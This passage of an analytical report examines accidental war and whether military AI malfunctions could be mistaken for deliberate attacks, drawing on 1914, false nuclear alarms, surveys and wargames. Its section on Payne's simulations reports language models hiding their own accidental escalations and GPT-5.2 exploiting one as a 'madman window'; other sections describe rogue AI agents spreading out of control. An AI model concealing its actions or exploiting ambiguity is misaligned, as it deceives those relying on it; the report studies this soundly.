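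Much of the argument is about 1914, the usual example of a war that ran out of control. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military timetables overwhelmed the politicians. He argues that the continental governments gave remarkably little thought to the terms of a possible settlement, and that they accepted a risk of war because that risk put pressure on the other side. His critic Dale Copeland blames Germany far more, saying that it preferred a continental war to a compromise. They disagree about who was responsible, but neither describes an accident. In *The problem with accidental war*, Quackenbush (2023) complains that theories of deterrence and bargaining still rely on the idea of accidental war even though modern research on 1914 has undermined it.

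The sceptics are probably right that wars nearly always start because leaders decide to fight, but Johnson's decision rested on a false report. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960) that decisions cause wars and accidents can trigger those decisions, so governments need to constrain the decisions as well as prevent the accidents.

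Sorting past wars into chosen and accidental ones is also difficult. *Is War Rational?* (Lindley, 2001) cites a count in which the states that started wars won 42 out of 58, which suggests that they often calculated correctly. But a state can win a war it began by mistake. Lindley also points out that three leading experts on 1914 could not agree on how far miscalculation had caused the war, despite the mass of evidence. One of them, Scott Sagan, thought the offensive strategies of 1914 were rational responses to political aims.

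### Near misses and missing cases

Sagan is nevertheless one of the main critics of complacency about nuclear accidents. For his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, he searched American military records for accidents that could have led to nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. Its operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came into view. NORAD could be sure the report was false only when no explosion followed.

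Sagan argued that extra safety devices can make a system more complicated and create new ways for it to fail, and that organisations tend to hide their errors instead of learning from them. An optimist can reply that the safeguards worked, since nobody fired in 1962. Sagan's evidence shows that the public record had left out some frightening accidents, though not how close any of them came to causing a war.

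His approach also exposes a weakness in the sceptics' argument. They count how many wars began by accident, but a government worried about the next false alarm needs to know what share of accidents lead to war. If one alarm in 1,000 led to war, a list of past wars might well contain no examples, and the risk would still be intolerable with nuclear weapons.

The known cases are a biased sample, and they could either overstate or understate how often a misread accident leads to force. False alarms that end quietly often stay secret, which may make force seem more common than it is. But if a state retaliates for an accident and never discovers its mistake, historians will record the accident as an attack and leave it out of the count. Without the intercepts and the witnesses, they might still describe the events of 4 August 1964 in the Gulf of Tonkin as a naval battle.

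All-out nuclear war would distort the record further, since it might leave few historians to study the alarm that started it. Anyone looking back on decades of harmless alarms necessarily lives in a world where none of them led to catastrophe. This bias matters less for smaller wars, which leave plenty of survivors to count them. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), the physicist Max Tegmark guesses that a nuclear war would most likely start by accident, but says nobody knows the probability and estimates vary widely.

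### What ten peaceful alarms can prove

No false alarm has led to a nuclear war. To see how much comfort that gives, suppose that every serious alarm has the same chance, q, of causing one, and that the alarms are independent. The chance that n alarms pass without a war is then (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that would make such a peaceful record only 5% likely:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

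For ten alarms this gives about 26%. Even if each alarm had a one-in-four chance of starting a nuclear war, ten in a row would still pass without war about one time in 18. The true chance is probably far lower, but the evidence for that comes from how each alarm ended and how many further steps a launch would have needed, because ten alarms are too few to show it.

Counting more alarms lowers the upper bound on the chance of war per alarm, but not the bound for the whole period. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) counts 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984, which would lower the bound to 0.26% per alarm. At that rate, 1,152 alarms would still have a 95% chance of causing at least one war over the eight years. The bound for the whole period stays at 95% because the peaceful record is only one observation of that period.

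Most of those alarms must have been minor, since few are known to have set any forces in motion. Others looked very serious. On 5 October 1960, according to the same source, NORAD's system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty because a radar in Greenland had picked up echoes from the Moon. Averaging minor and serious alarms hides the danger of the worst ones. If nine out of ten alarms happened in calm years and one in a severe crisis, there is only one crisis case to learn from, and the upper bound for crisis alarms is 95%.

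The alarms are not independent either. If a faulty part causes two alarms in a week, officers will find the second easier to dismiss, so it adds little evidence. Ten alarms in five such pairs would provide about as much evidence as five independent alarms, which raises the bound to 45%. Officers and engineers also learn from each alarm, which may make the next one safer, at least until they get new machines that fail in new ways.

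### What separated restraint from force

Cases that led to the use of force come first in the table. "Correction" means the time until the people responding, or the wider public, had good reason to think the first reading was wrong.

| Event | How some or all observers read it | Response | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Maine* explodes, 1898 | Spanish mine | War two months later | Decades |
| German bombs hit London, 1940 | Deliberate raid on the city | British raid on Berlin | Too late to prevent it |
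| Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964 | Torpedo attack | Air strikes and resolution | Doubts in an hour, NSA study public in 2005 |
| Flight 007 strays, 1983 | Spy plane | Soviet fighter shoots it down | After the shot |
| Flight 655 approaches a cruiser, 1988 | Attacking fighter | Cruiser shoots it down | After the shot |
| Flight PS752 leaves Tehran, 2020 | Cruise missile | Iranian unit shoots it down | After the shot |
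| Flight 8243 nears Grozny, 2024 | Perhaps a drone | Russian air defences hit it | After the shot |
| Moon on radar, 1960 | Missile attack | No retaliation | Same day |
| U-2 shot down over Cuba, 1962 | Shot ordered by Moscow | Washington holds back | Decades |
| Test tape on radar, 1962 | Missile from Cuba | No retaliation | Minutes |
| Gulf of Tonkin, 18 September 1964 | Attack by boats | Strikes prepared, not ordered | No debris found in the following days |
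| K-129 and *Scorpion* sink, 1968 | Sunk by the rival navy | No retaliation known | Years, still disputed |
| Rocket debris on radar, October 1979 | Submarine missile | None | Minutes |
| Exercise data at NORAD, November 1979 | Massive missile attack | Fighters and command aircraft take off | Under six minutes |
| Failed chip at NORAD, June 1980 | Missile attack | Bomber engines started | Minutes |
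| Sunlight in Soviet satellite, 1983 | Five missiles | None known | Minutes |
| Flight 007 shot down, 1983 | Knowing murder of civilians | Sanctions | Two days in secret, years in public |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Possible cover for attack | Soviet aircraft armed | About a week |
| Flight 655 shot down, 1988 | Knowing attack | Lawsuit | Iran still rejects it |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Possible missile | Alert | Minutes, in most accounts |
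| Embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Deliberate strike | Protests, talks suspended | China rejected it |
| *Kursk* sinks, 2000 | Collision with NATO submarine | None | Two years |
| BrahMos lands in Pakistan, 2022 | Possible test by India | Missile prepared, not fired | Two days |
| Przewodów, 2022 | Russian attack | NATO consults | About a day |
| Drones over Poland, 2025 | Russian test of NATO | Drones shot down, defences reinforced | Unresolved |
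| School in Minab, 2026 | Deliberate strike | War already under way | Disputed |

Force followed in seven of these 26 cases, but that is not a usable rate because the public is far more likely to hear about an airliner that a crew shoots down than one that a crew decides to leave alone.

In four of the seven cases, air-defence forces fired at an aircraft within minutes or hours of detecting it. They already had weapons ready, and their commanders could approve the shot without asking the head of government. In the other three, a government was already at war, or close to war, with the country it blamed, and a reprisal did not seem to risk national ruin. A nuclear reprisal would have carried that risk. In most of the missile alarms, officers also quickly got good evidence that there was no attack, so it is unclear from these cases whether the fear of nuclear war or the better evidence did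 more to prevent a nuclear reprisal.

A state that doesn't go to war after an accident may still believe it was attacked, since states often tolerate attacks they know were deliberate. The CNAS commentary gives the example of a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group that killed three American soldiers in January 2024 but didn't start a war between the United States and Iran.

Extra time helped only when the decision to strike depended on what the investigation found. Johnson approved the strikes more than eight hours before the first take-off, and Herrick had already suggested a search, but Johnson did not make the strikes wait for one. In September the strikes did have to wait for the search, and they never took place.

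Some nuclear arrangements make such waiting harder. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to guarantee retaliation if the country's leaders were killed. Accounts of it differ, but once someone had activated it, its sensors would monitor for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If they detected one and the system could not reach the General Staff, it would wait 15 minutes to an hour, then give duty officers in a bunker the authority to launch. An accidental explosion and a broken communications line could have left the decision to a few officers who had nobody to ask what had happened.

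## Experiments on how accidents are read when AI is involved

Past crises offer little direct evidence of how a government would react if a rival's AI system caused a deadly accident. Researchers have therefore used surveys and simulated crises, in which they can keep the accident the same and change only the machine involved.

These studies measure perceived intent (whether an observer thinks somebody meant the harm), blame (how far the observer holds somebody responsible for it), and the wish to retaliate. These don't always go together. Azerbaijan's president, for example, did not accuse Russia of hitting Flight 8243 on purpose, but he still demanded punishment.

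### Experts judging a rival's AI weapon

The most direct evidence comes from two survey experiments on American national security experts, reported in *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022). In one scenario, an accident with a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought the accident more deserving of retaliation if the weapon used AI than if only humans operated it. The paper concludes that such experts are less forgiving of AI systems than of people who make similar mistakes.

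They also found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI rather than humans had analysed the intelligence. Distrust of AI could explain both results. People who think AI is unreliable may hesitate to act on its analysis, and may also be angry with a rival that lets it control a weapon.

The same distrust could also make an accident easier to believe in. If AI weapons have a reputation for going wrong, an observer may be less likely to think that a strike was deliberate. Suppose the observer puts the probability of a deliberate attack at p. Let R(attack) be the chance that the observer would want to retaliate for an attack, and R(accident) the chance of wanting to retaliate for an accident. The overall chance is then

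p × R(attack) + (1 − p) × R(accident)

Some invented numbers show how the two effects could offset each other.

| | Crewed weapon | AI weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a deliberate attack, p | 50% | 30% |
| Wish to retaliate for an attack | 80% | 80% |
| Wish to retaliate for an accident | 20% | 40% |
| Overall wish to retaliate | 50% | 52% |

In this example, AI doubles the wish to retaliate for an accident but barely changes the overall figure, because the observer is also more likely to believe that it was an accident. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's finding is about the third row. It suggests that convincing experts a strike was an accident may calm them less if an AI weapon was involved, but it doesn't suggest that they would be more likely to mistake the accident for an attack.

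The finding has other limits. All the experts were American, and Chinese or Russian officers might react differently. People answering a survey also risk nothing by recommending retaliation. The study appeared in October 2022, and experts' trust in AI may have changed a lot since then.

### Whom people blame for a machine's mistake

Research on ordinary people suggests that whom they blame depends partly on their beliefs about machines. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) presents three studies of how people blame AI systems, their developers and their users for harmful decisions. In the first, how participants divided blame was related to how harmful they thought the decision was and to their attitudes to AI. In the third, the researchers tried to change how autonomous the AI seemed but failed, so they examined participants' written reasons and found that the most important factor was whether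 people thought a machine could be blamed at all.

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) surveyed 3,315 US residents, recruited online. Participants read about harm caused by an automated system or a person, described as either supervised by a human or completely autonomous. They rated the actor, and others such as the manufacturer, on responsibility, awareness and how much punishment they deserved. Asking about awareness separately is useful because someone may want to punish a machine without believing it knew what it was doing.

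That urge is hard to satisfy because, according to the study, destroying a robot may not express condemnation the way punishing a person does. After a military accident, people who get no satisfaction from blaming the weapon might direct more of their anger at the state that deployed it. This could help explain why Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts were less forgiving of AI, but it is a guess. The blame studies asked members of the public about legal and moral responsibility, and experts advising on a crisis may think differently.

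### Losing a drone

Uncrewed machines can also make a crisis less dangerous. Erik Lin-Greenberg, one of the two researchers behind the survey of experts, has also studied reactions to the loss of a drone using wargames, in which people play officials or commanders in an invented crisis. Such games put players in complex situations for which there is little real-world data (War on the Rocks). In his games, national security professionals responded less aggressively when an enemy shot down their drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft.

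A real case from June 2019 fits this result. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, and President Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He also suggested that an Iranian officer might have fired by mistake, although Iran said publicly that it had hit the drone on purpose. Trump may have believed it was a mistake, or he may have found that a convenient reason not to retaliate.

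The drone results are consistent with the survey of experts, because a state that loses a drone loses only a machine, whereas the rival's AI weapon in the survey killed American troops. In Dafoe and colleagues' experiment, a fatal collision also raised support for force more than a near miss did. An AI system may therefore provoke less anger when it is the only loss and more when it kills somebody, so the drone evidence gives little reassurance about an AI weapon that sinks a crewed ship.

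### Language models with secret accidents

AI could also advise a government on how to interpret a rival's behaviour. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, every player announced an intended move and then chose a real one, which could be different. The options ran in 30 steps from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see the other's move.

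Payne added random accidents to represent miscommunication, unauthorised acts and technical failures. An accident could happen once a player chose to announce that it was considering nuclear weapons, or to do something more aggressive. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the player had rated the risk of miscalculation. An accident moved the player's action one to three steps up the escalation ladder. The player learned that the change was unintended, but the opponent saw only the more aggressive action.

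Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The models' instructions prompted them to consider explaining accidents in their public statements, but no model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended. Some models treated an accident as an opportunity. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its own accidents had opened a "'madman' window", because the opponent might now think GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably.

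It is unclear whether this silence was a failure of communication. Payne suggests that it may have been strategic, with ambiguity serving the models' interests, and the game did give players some reason to stay silent. The more aggressive side gained territory, so a player benefited from looking willing to escalate, and admitting an accident would have shown that it had not intended to go so far. An opponent also could not have checked the claim. Leaders in a real crisis have stronger reasons to explain themselves, since they and their countries have to live with the result.

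### Whether the models misread each other

Payne reports that the models interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression, and calls this a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error. He gives two quotations as evidence but no count of how often it happened. After an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". After another accident by Claude, Gemini wrote that Claude had gone beyond its stated intent in four of the last five turns.

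These readings may have been reasonable. An opponent saw the same thing whether a player's action was accidental or deliberate, so it had to rely on the player's record. In Claude's record, 70% of actions in the middle of the ladder and 60% of those at the top were more aggressive than it had announced. Even if every action at those levels had carried the maximum 15% chance of an accident, accidents would explain only about a fifth to a quarter of these cases, so an opponent that always assumed the escalation was deliberate would usually have been right.

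Gemini's comment is even easier to defend. If accidents happen 15% of the time, the chance of at least four accidents in five turns is about 0.2%. Claude had almost certainly been escalating on purpose, as Gemini said, though Gemini may have been wrong about the most recent escalation.

The simulation's design also encouraged suspicion. To imitate human memory, each player was repeatedly shown occasions when the opponent's nuclear moves had gone far beyond what it had announced, under the heading "significant past deceptions". Payne describes no exception for accidents. If there was none, some accidents were labelled as deceptions, and a model that repeated the label was partly following its briefing. A better test would omit the label and compare matched accidents and deliberate escalations, with some clue that would let a careful observer tell them apart.

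*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a blog post with a deliberately misleading headline, also criticises the accidents because they could only make an action more aggressive, and because they began just nine steps below all-out nuclear war while moving players up to three steps at a time. Accidents caused two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a more limited nuclear campaign in the other. Both games then ended, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain what had happened.

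Payne says clearly that accidents caused these two wars, but elsewhere describes GPT-5.2 as willing to go that far. The post rightly objects to this and to charts that count accidental moves as the models' choices. The rule is easier to defend as a way to study how states misread each other's accidents. A rival will rarely notice a missile that accidentally fails to launch, so the accidents that alarm other states are mostly ones that look aggressive.

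The aggression in Payne's games may also be largely due to their design. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a similar game between two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The AI players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and unlike Payne they let the players describe their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's games mattered. They did not test accidents, but a player told to win may also interpret an accident differently from one that sets its own goals.

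OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since Payne's tournament, and Payne warned that new versions might behave differently. The results are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong when a language model interprets a rival's actions than of how today's models would behave.

### A misfire in the Taiwan Strait

Games with human players are slower and more expensive, but their results are easier to apply to human governments. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams, up from 107 experts in an earlier version of the study. The teams advised the American president during a crisis in which small Chinese militia vessels crowded an aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait.

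In the first half, the teams recommended how to use a new AI system that could choose targets and fire the group's defensive weapons. Lamparth and colleagues randomly told them that it assessed threats correctly either 70–85% or 95–99% of the time, and that its crew had either basic or thorough training. In the second half, the president had switched on the system, regardless of the team's advice. An American destroyer that was part of the system then fired on the militia vessels, causing many Chinese casualties. The teams learned that the system had not worked as intended and had to plan what to do next.

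China's behaviour after the misfire had a statistically detectable effect on the experts' choices, but the AI's accuracy and the crew's training did not. Some teams heard that China was asserting control over the sea and air around Taiwan, while others heard that it was calling for calm and had pulled its vessels back from the carrier group.

The players were on the side whose weapon had misfired, so the game did not test how the victims would judge its intent, which was scripted in advance. In the calmer version, the Chinese foreign ministry condemned American "aggression" but did not retaliate at once, and in both versions people on Chinese social media demanded that the government punish the United States. These reactions are plausible, but they are assumptions rather than findings.

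The game does offer some evidence about the state that has to explain an accident. Among teams that had chosen aggressive options before the misfire, 94% chose them again afterwards, while 65% of the teams that had chosen restraint now chose aggressive options. These figures are less alarming than they sound because the researchers counted gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo as aggressive. The list of responses included diplomacy and information operations but no separate option to admit the error or switch the system off. Teams could describe such steps in their written plans, and it would be useful to know how many did.

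Lamparth and colleagues also had older OpenAI models simulate teams of experts in the same game. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no statistically detectable difference to the models' choices. This is a reason not to substitute games between language models for studies of how people would react. League and Dawson, who support AI wargames, agree that games played only by AI reveal far more about the models than about how humans would fight.

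### Playing the Chinese side

Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran a game in autumn 2025 that also involved an AI-enabled defensive system. Keating (2026), a foreign policy correspondent for Vox, played a high-ranking Chinese general. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, he describes a crisis over Taiwan, set in May 2026, that brought the players to the brink of all-out war. He uses the game to illustrate how such a system could make a military crisis spin out of control.

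Putting players on the Chinese side comes closer to testing how a rival would react. But the other players were congressional-style staffers and China specialists in Washington, so their decisions show what Americans think Chinese generals would do. If Americans expect China to be more aggressive or more coordinated than it is, they will probably play it that way. Keating's account also describes only one game. To learn how much the AI contributed, researchers would have to run the same crisis with a human crew making the same mistake.

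### A cyberattack without a known author

A cyberattack raises a harder problem because the victim may not know which state, if any, was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials. They first faced a massive cyberattack that the government could not trace. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents, programs that act on their own, had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer systems for unknown reasons.

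Smith and colleagues found that the participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they thought China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else was behind the attack. The participants wanted better ways to identify the source quickly. Many also thought that current American capabilities would be inadequate against this kind of attack, and that investigators would need help from AI companies and the owners of the affected networks.

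The exercise was meant to reveal gaps in American planning, not to measure bias. Each run lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 participants. The main findings describe the discussions without counting how many people favoured each response, and the exercise included no comparison with an attack by human hackers. The findings therefore don't show whether people are too quick to suspect a state.

They do show how much could depend on an early guess. Officials who suspected China and retaliated in the first week would have attacked a country that had ordered nothing, and China might then have had good reason to respond. The categories could also overlap in a real case. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, officials could accept that Beijing had not ordered the attack and still blame it for losing control of them.

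In the exercise, the organisers eventually told everyone that rogue AI agents were responsible. A real government would have to judge whether such a finding was reliable, perhaps using evidence from the country it suspected.

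## Would a military AI malfunction be read as an attack?

The argument that a military AI accident could lead a rival to use force has five premises:

1. Military AI will sometimes act as its commanders did not intend.
2. From outside, such an act will look like an ordered one.
3. A rival will tend to read it as ordered.
4. Nobody will correct that reading in time.
5. The rival will respond with force.

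All five have to hold in the same incident, so the chance that any one incident leads to force may be small. Suppose half of unintended acts look ordered, a rival believes that half of those were ordered, the belief goes uncorrected 30% of the time, and the rival then uses force 20% of the time. Only 1.5% of incidents would lead to force. But over 20 such incidents, the chance of at least one forceful response would be about 26%.

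These figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown. There is good evidence that military AI will do things its commanders did not want, and much weaker evidence that a rival would respond with force.

### Acts that commanders did not intend

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, is older than modern machine learning but already automated much of the work of identifying targets. It endangered friendly aircraft three times during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Machine Failing*. On 23 March a Patriot shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. About a week later, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. The three incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

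The equipment for telling friends from enemies worked badly, as training exercises had already shown. Patriot radars operating close together could also produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles that did not exist. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide.

Britain had no reason to think that Washington had ordered an attack on a British aircraft, so the Tornado case reveals little about how a rival would react. The F-16 case is more worrying because the pilot fired a missile in response to a friendly radar that threatened the aircraft.

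Some recent failures involve newer systems. In April 2026 a YFQ-42, a prototype American uncrewed combat aircraft, crashed because of a glitch in its new autopilot, the manufacturer's president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Three months later a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, operators apparently programmed such drones to fly to a chosen site and select a final target there, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that this one failed to get round a building and exploded short of its target.

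Neither case fits the argument perfectly. The prototype harmed no other state, and the drone's operators did mean to attack the petrol station. Nobody has established whether AI contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. But such weapons are still new, and the public hears about only some of their failures.

The best reason to expect few accidents is that militaries want their weapons to work and test them strictly (Horowitz, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, 2026). But testers had found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles that home in on radars, and the army fielded it without a fix. Militaries also have a reason to accept some unpredictability, because an adaptable enemy could easily beat a perfectly predictable weapon (Leys, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, 2018). CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, warns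 that existing methods of making AI more robust tend to solve one problem while making another worse.

### What the act looks like from outside

Two features of AI could make its accidents harder to recognise than those of human crews.

Many weapons may run the same software, so they may malfunction together. Suppose three armed vessels each have a 1% chance of wrongly firing when a certain kind of ship passes. If their errors are independent, all three will fire by mistake in about one in a million such encounters. If they share a fault and receive similar sensor data, all three may fire by mistake in one in a hundred.

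Suppose the victim starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the rival has ordered an attack, and is certain that all three vessels would fire if it had. After they fire, the victim will conclude that an order is 99.9% likely if it assumes the vessels' errors are independent, but only about 9% likely if it allows for a shared fault. Poland's argument in 2025 that so many drones could not have strayed by accident also depended on their errors being independent.

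Uncrewed systems can fail together. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (Mejias and Roberts, 2026) discusses a display of about a thousand drones that went badly wrong above Sydney Harbour in May 2026. The festival crowd had no reason to suspect an attack, but a navy would have one if it saw a dozen armed vessels turn towards it.

A careful observer could try to distinguish a malfunction from a planned attack by looking at the targets and timing. Planners choose valuable targets and a good moment, whereas faulty weapons fire wherever they meet the conditions that trigger the fault. This test fails if only one side's forces create those conditions. For example, software that misinterprets one navy's sonar would attack only that navy's ships, as a planned attack might.

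The other feature is apparent purpose. Pakistan held back in 2022 partly because a single unarmed missile that hit nothing important made little sense as an attack. An AI system pursuing a goal its commanders did not mean to give it could choose sensible targets, avoid defences and keep attacking. Leys suggests that a system might adopt a strategy of pre-emptive strikes that its commanders never foresaw. He compares this with AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go whose games against itself were so strange that experts described them as "from an alternate dimension".

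Real weapons have provided little evidence of this so far. The Patriots misidentified aircraft, and the YFQ-42 had a faulty autopilot. An attack by even a very competent rogue system would also lack much of what usually accompanies an ordered one, such as troop movements, political demands and the kind of preparations for retaliation that the *Scorpion* inquiry looked for.

### Whether a rival would assume an order

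Governments tend to see their rivals as more coordinated than they are, as Jervis argued in 1968. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, adds that states tend to assume the worst when others acquire offensive weapons, because they cannot be sure what the weapons are for. With AI, they may not know how good the weapons are either. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that analysts can count a rival's ships and tanks but have no comparable way to measure its military AI. Arms races also encourage exaggeration. In the 1950s, for example, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviets led in bombers and missiles. A government that overrates a rival's AI will be too slow to believe that the AI made a mistake, much as Chinese students in 1999 thought American weapons were too good to hit China's embassy in Belgrade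 by accident.

However, AI has a reputation for failing in strange ways, which should make accidents easier to believe in. Which effect is stronger may change over time. In Horowitz's model, people first trust a new technology too much, then too little after accidents and disappointment, and eventually about as much as its performance warrants. The model is about a state's trust in its own systems, but people probably judge a rival's systems similarly. If so, a rival would be most likely to mistake an accident for an attack in the first stage, when the systems are also least reliable.

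A reputation for unreliability also makes it easier to pass off a deliberate attack as an AI accident. A government that knows this will discount claims of an accident, even when they are true.

A government may accept a claim that an attack was an accident without fully believing it. In one of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish jet carrying several prominent politicians. Russia says that its autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Turkey wants the United States to strike back. Leys argues that the possibility of an accident could give Washington a face-saving reason to refuse, whether or not Russia is telling the truth. This only helps if Washington already wants to avoid a fight, and Leys accepts that leaders might retaliate anyway to protect their credibility. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's survey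 also found that American experts were less forgiving when a deadly accident involved an AI weapon.

### Whether anyone can correct the mistake in time

A country whose military AI malfunctions may have hours or days to explain the accident if people decide how the victim responds, but only seconds if the victim's own AI weapons respond. Leys compares the danger to "flash crashes" in financial markets, which some people blame on trading programs that keep reacting to each other's sales before anyone notices. AI Frontiers adds that rival military AI systems will probably meet for the first time in a live crisis, since no country will reveal its best systems in advance.

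The evidence may also disappear. In another of Leys's scenarios, an American drone attacks a Chinese air-defence system, and the clash destroys both machines and the records that could explain it. A war follows, and two weeks later the two sides agree a ceasefire. But an American underwater vehicle that has lost contact with its commanders does not receive the news and sinks a Chinese cruiser. The United States has to admit it cannot call off the other underwater vehicles, and China ends the talks. Some weapons already work without a link to an operator. Meduza reports that the drones sent to Zaporizhzhia had no antennas.

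Zaporizhzhia is also a more hopeful example, because the drone's computer was not encrypted. Ukrainian experts could examine its terrain images and work out from its code what kinds of targets it had been trained to recognise. That is closer to direct evidence of its makers' intent than investigators usually get from a missile. But the press report appeared seven weeks after the strike, and Kramer, in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, attributes the drone's identification to Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. The computer is also weak evidence of who built the weapon. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia does not sell it in Russia but buyers can get it through resale markets.

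Even if experts can examine the software, they may disagree about why it acted as it did. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that no comparable test exists for harmful behaviour in an AI system, and that methods for examining its inner workings are not yet conclusive enough for all experts to accept.

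AI might give leaders more time to decide, as well as less. AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a nuclear warning and decide on a response, and that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could leave them less than ten. Horowitz suggests that software could restore some of those minutes by recognising a launch sooner. But the software would have to learn mostly from simulations, because there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to train it on. In November 1979, the false data on NORAD's screens came from a simulated attack, the kind of data such software would have learned to treat as real.

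Better warning systems would also solve only part of the problem. They can show that no missiles are coming, which would have helped in 1983. But if a rival's weapon really has sunk a ship, better sensors will confirm the loss without showing whether anyone ordered the strike.

### Whether the response would be forceful

Governments have usually not responded with force when they wrongly suspected an attack. In most of the known exceptions, the people who fired were air-defence crews with weapons ready and little time to decide. AI will take over some air-defence work. Leys gives the example of the Phalanx, a gun on American warships that crews can set to fire at incoming missiles automatically, because they could lose the ship while waiting for approval.

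The loss of a machine provokes less anger than the loss of a crew. Leys contrasts the American outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized an American underwater drone that December. But he expects governments to send uncrewed patrols where they would not risk a pilot, which would make crises more frequent but each one less dangerous. The total risk could still rise. If there were three times as many encounters and each was half as likely to escalate, the number of escalations would go up by half. And if an AI weapon kills people, the lack of a crew on the attacking side would do little to reduce the victims' anger.

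The five premises require only that a person wrongly believes a rival has attacked, not that an AI launches anything. They could therefore hold even if people keep the most important decisions for themselves, which is a common reply. That reply is persuasive about nuclear launch. AI Frontiers argues that no political leader would give up the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and notes that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 to keep it in human hands. A study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects from China's armed forces found none for nuclear decisions.

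Human control is already looser below the nuclear level. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that relied on a map drawn by a person but chose its own target. Even when a person approves each shot, that may be a weak check. Horowitz cites experiments in which people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it didn't flag and followed its advice even when better evidence contradicted it.

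Promises of human control can also make it harder to convince a rival that a strike was an accident. If a state has said that a person approves every strike, the rival will reasonably conclude that someone approved even a strike caused by a malfunction.

### Confidence in surviving a first strike

Horowitz thinks the effect of AI on nuclear stability will depend mainly on how confident states are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident state can keep slow procedures and human checks. A state that fears losing its missiles or its leaders in the first minutes has more reason to automate its warning systems, let local commanders fire, or set up a response that needs no human order. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might find automation tempting.

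Fear of being disarmed also makes an accident more dangerous once it has happened, because a fearful state will act on a lower probability of attack. If a rival's underwater vehicle sank one of the state's few missile submarines, the state might see the loss as the start of an attempt to disarm it, even if the vehicle's software had only mistaken the submarine for something else.

AI could weaken that confidence by helping find mobile missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon, because an attacker would have to track all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and because underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly. CSET describes another danger, in which a state discovers that a rival has compromised one of its AI systems. The state would no longer be sure which of its weapons would work, and might strike first if war already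 seemed close.

Horowitz acknowledges there is no real evidence yet about how AI affects nuclear stability, so the theory is based on reasoning about incentives. That reasoning is sound, but it explains which states would take risks better than how a confident state would interpret an accident.

### Two warships in innocent passage

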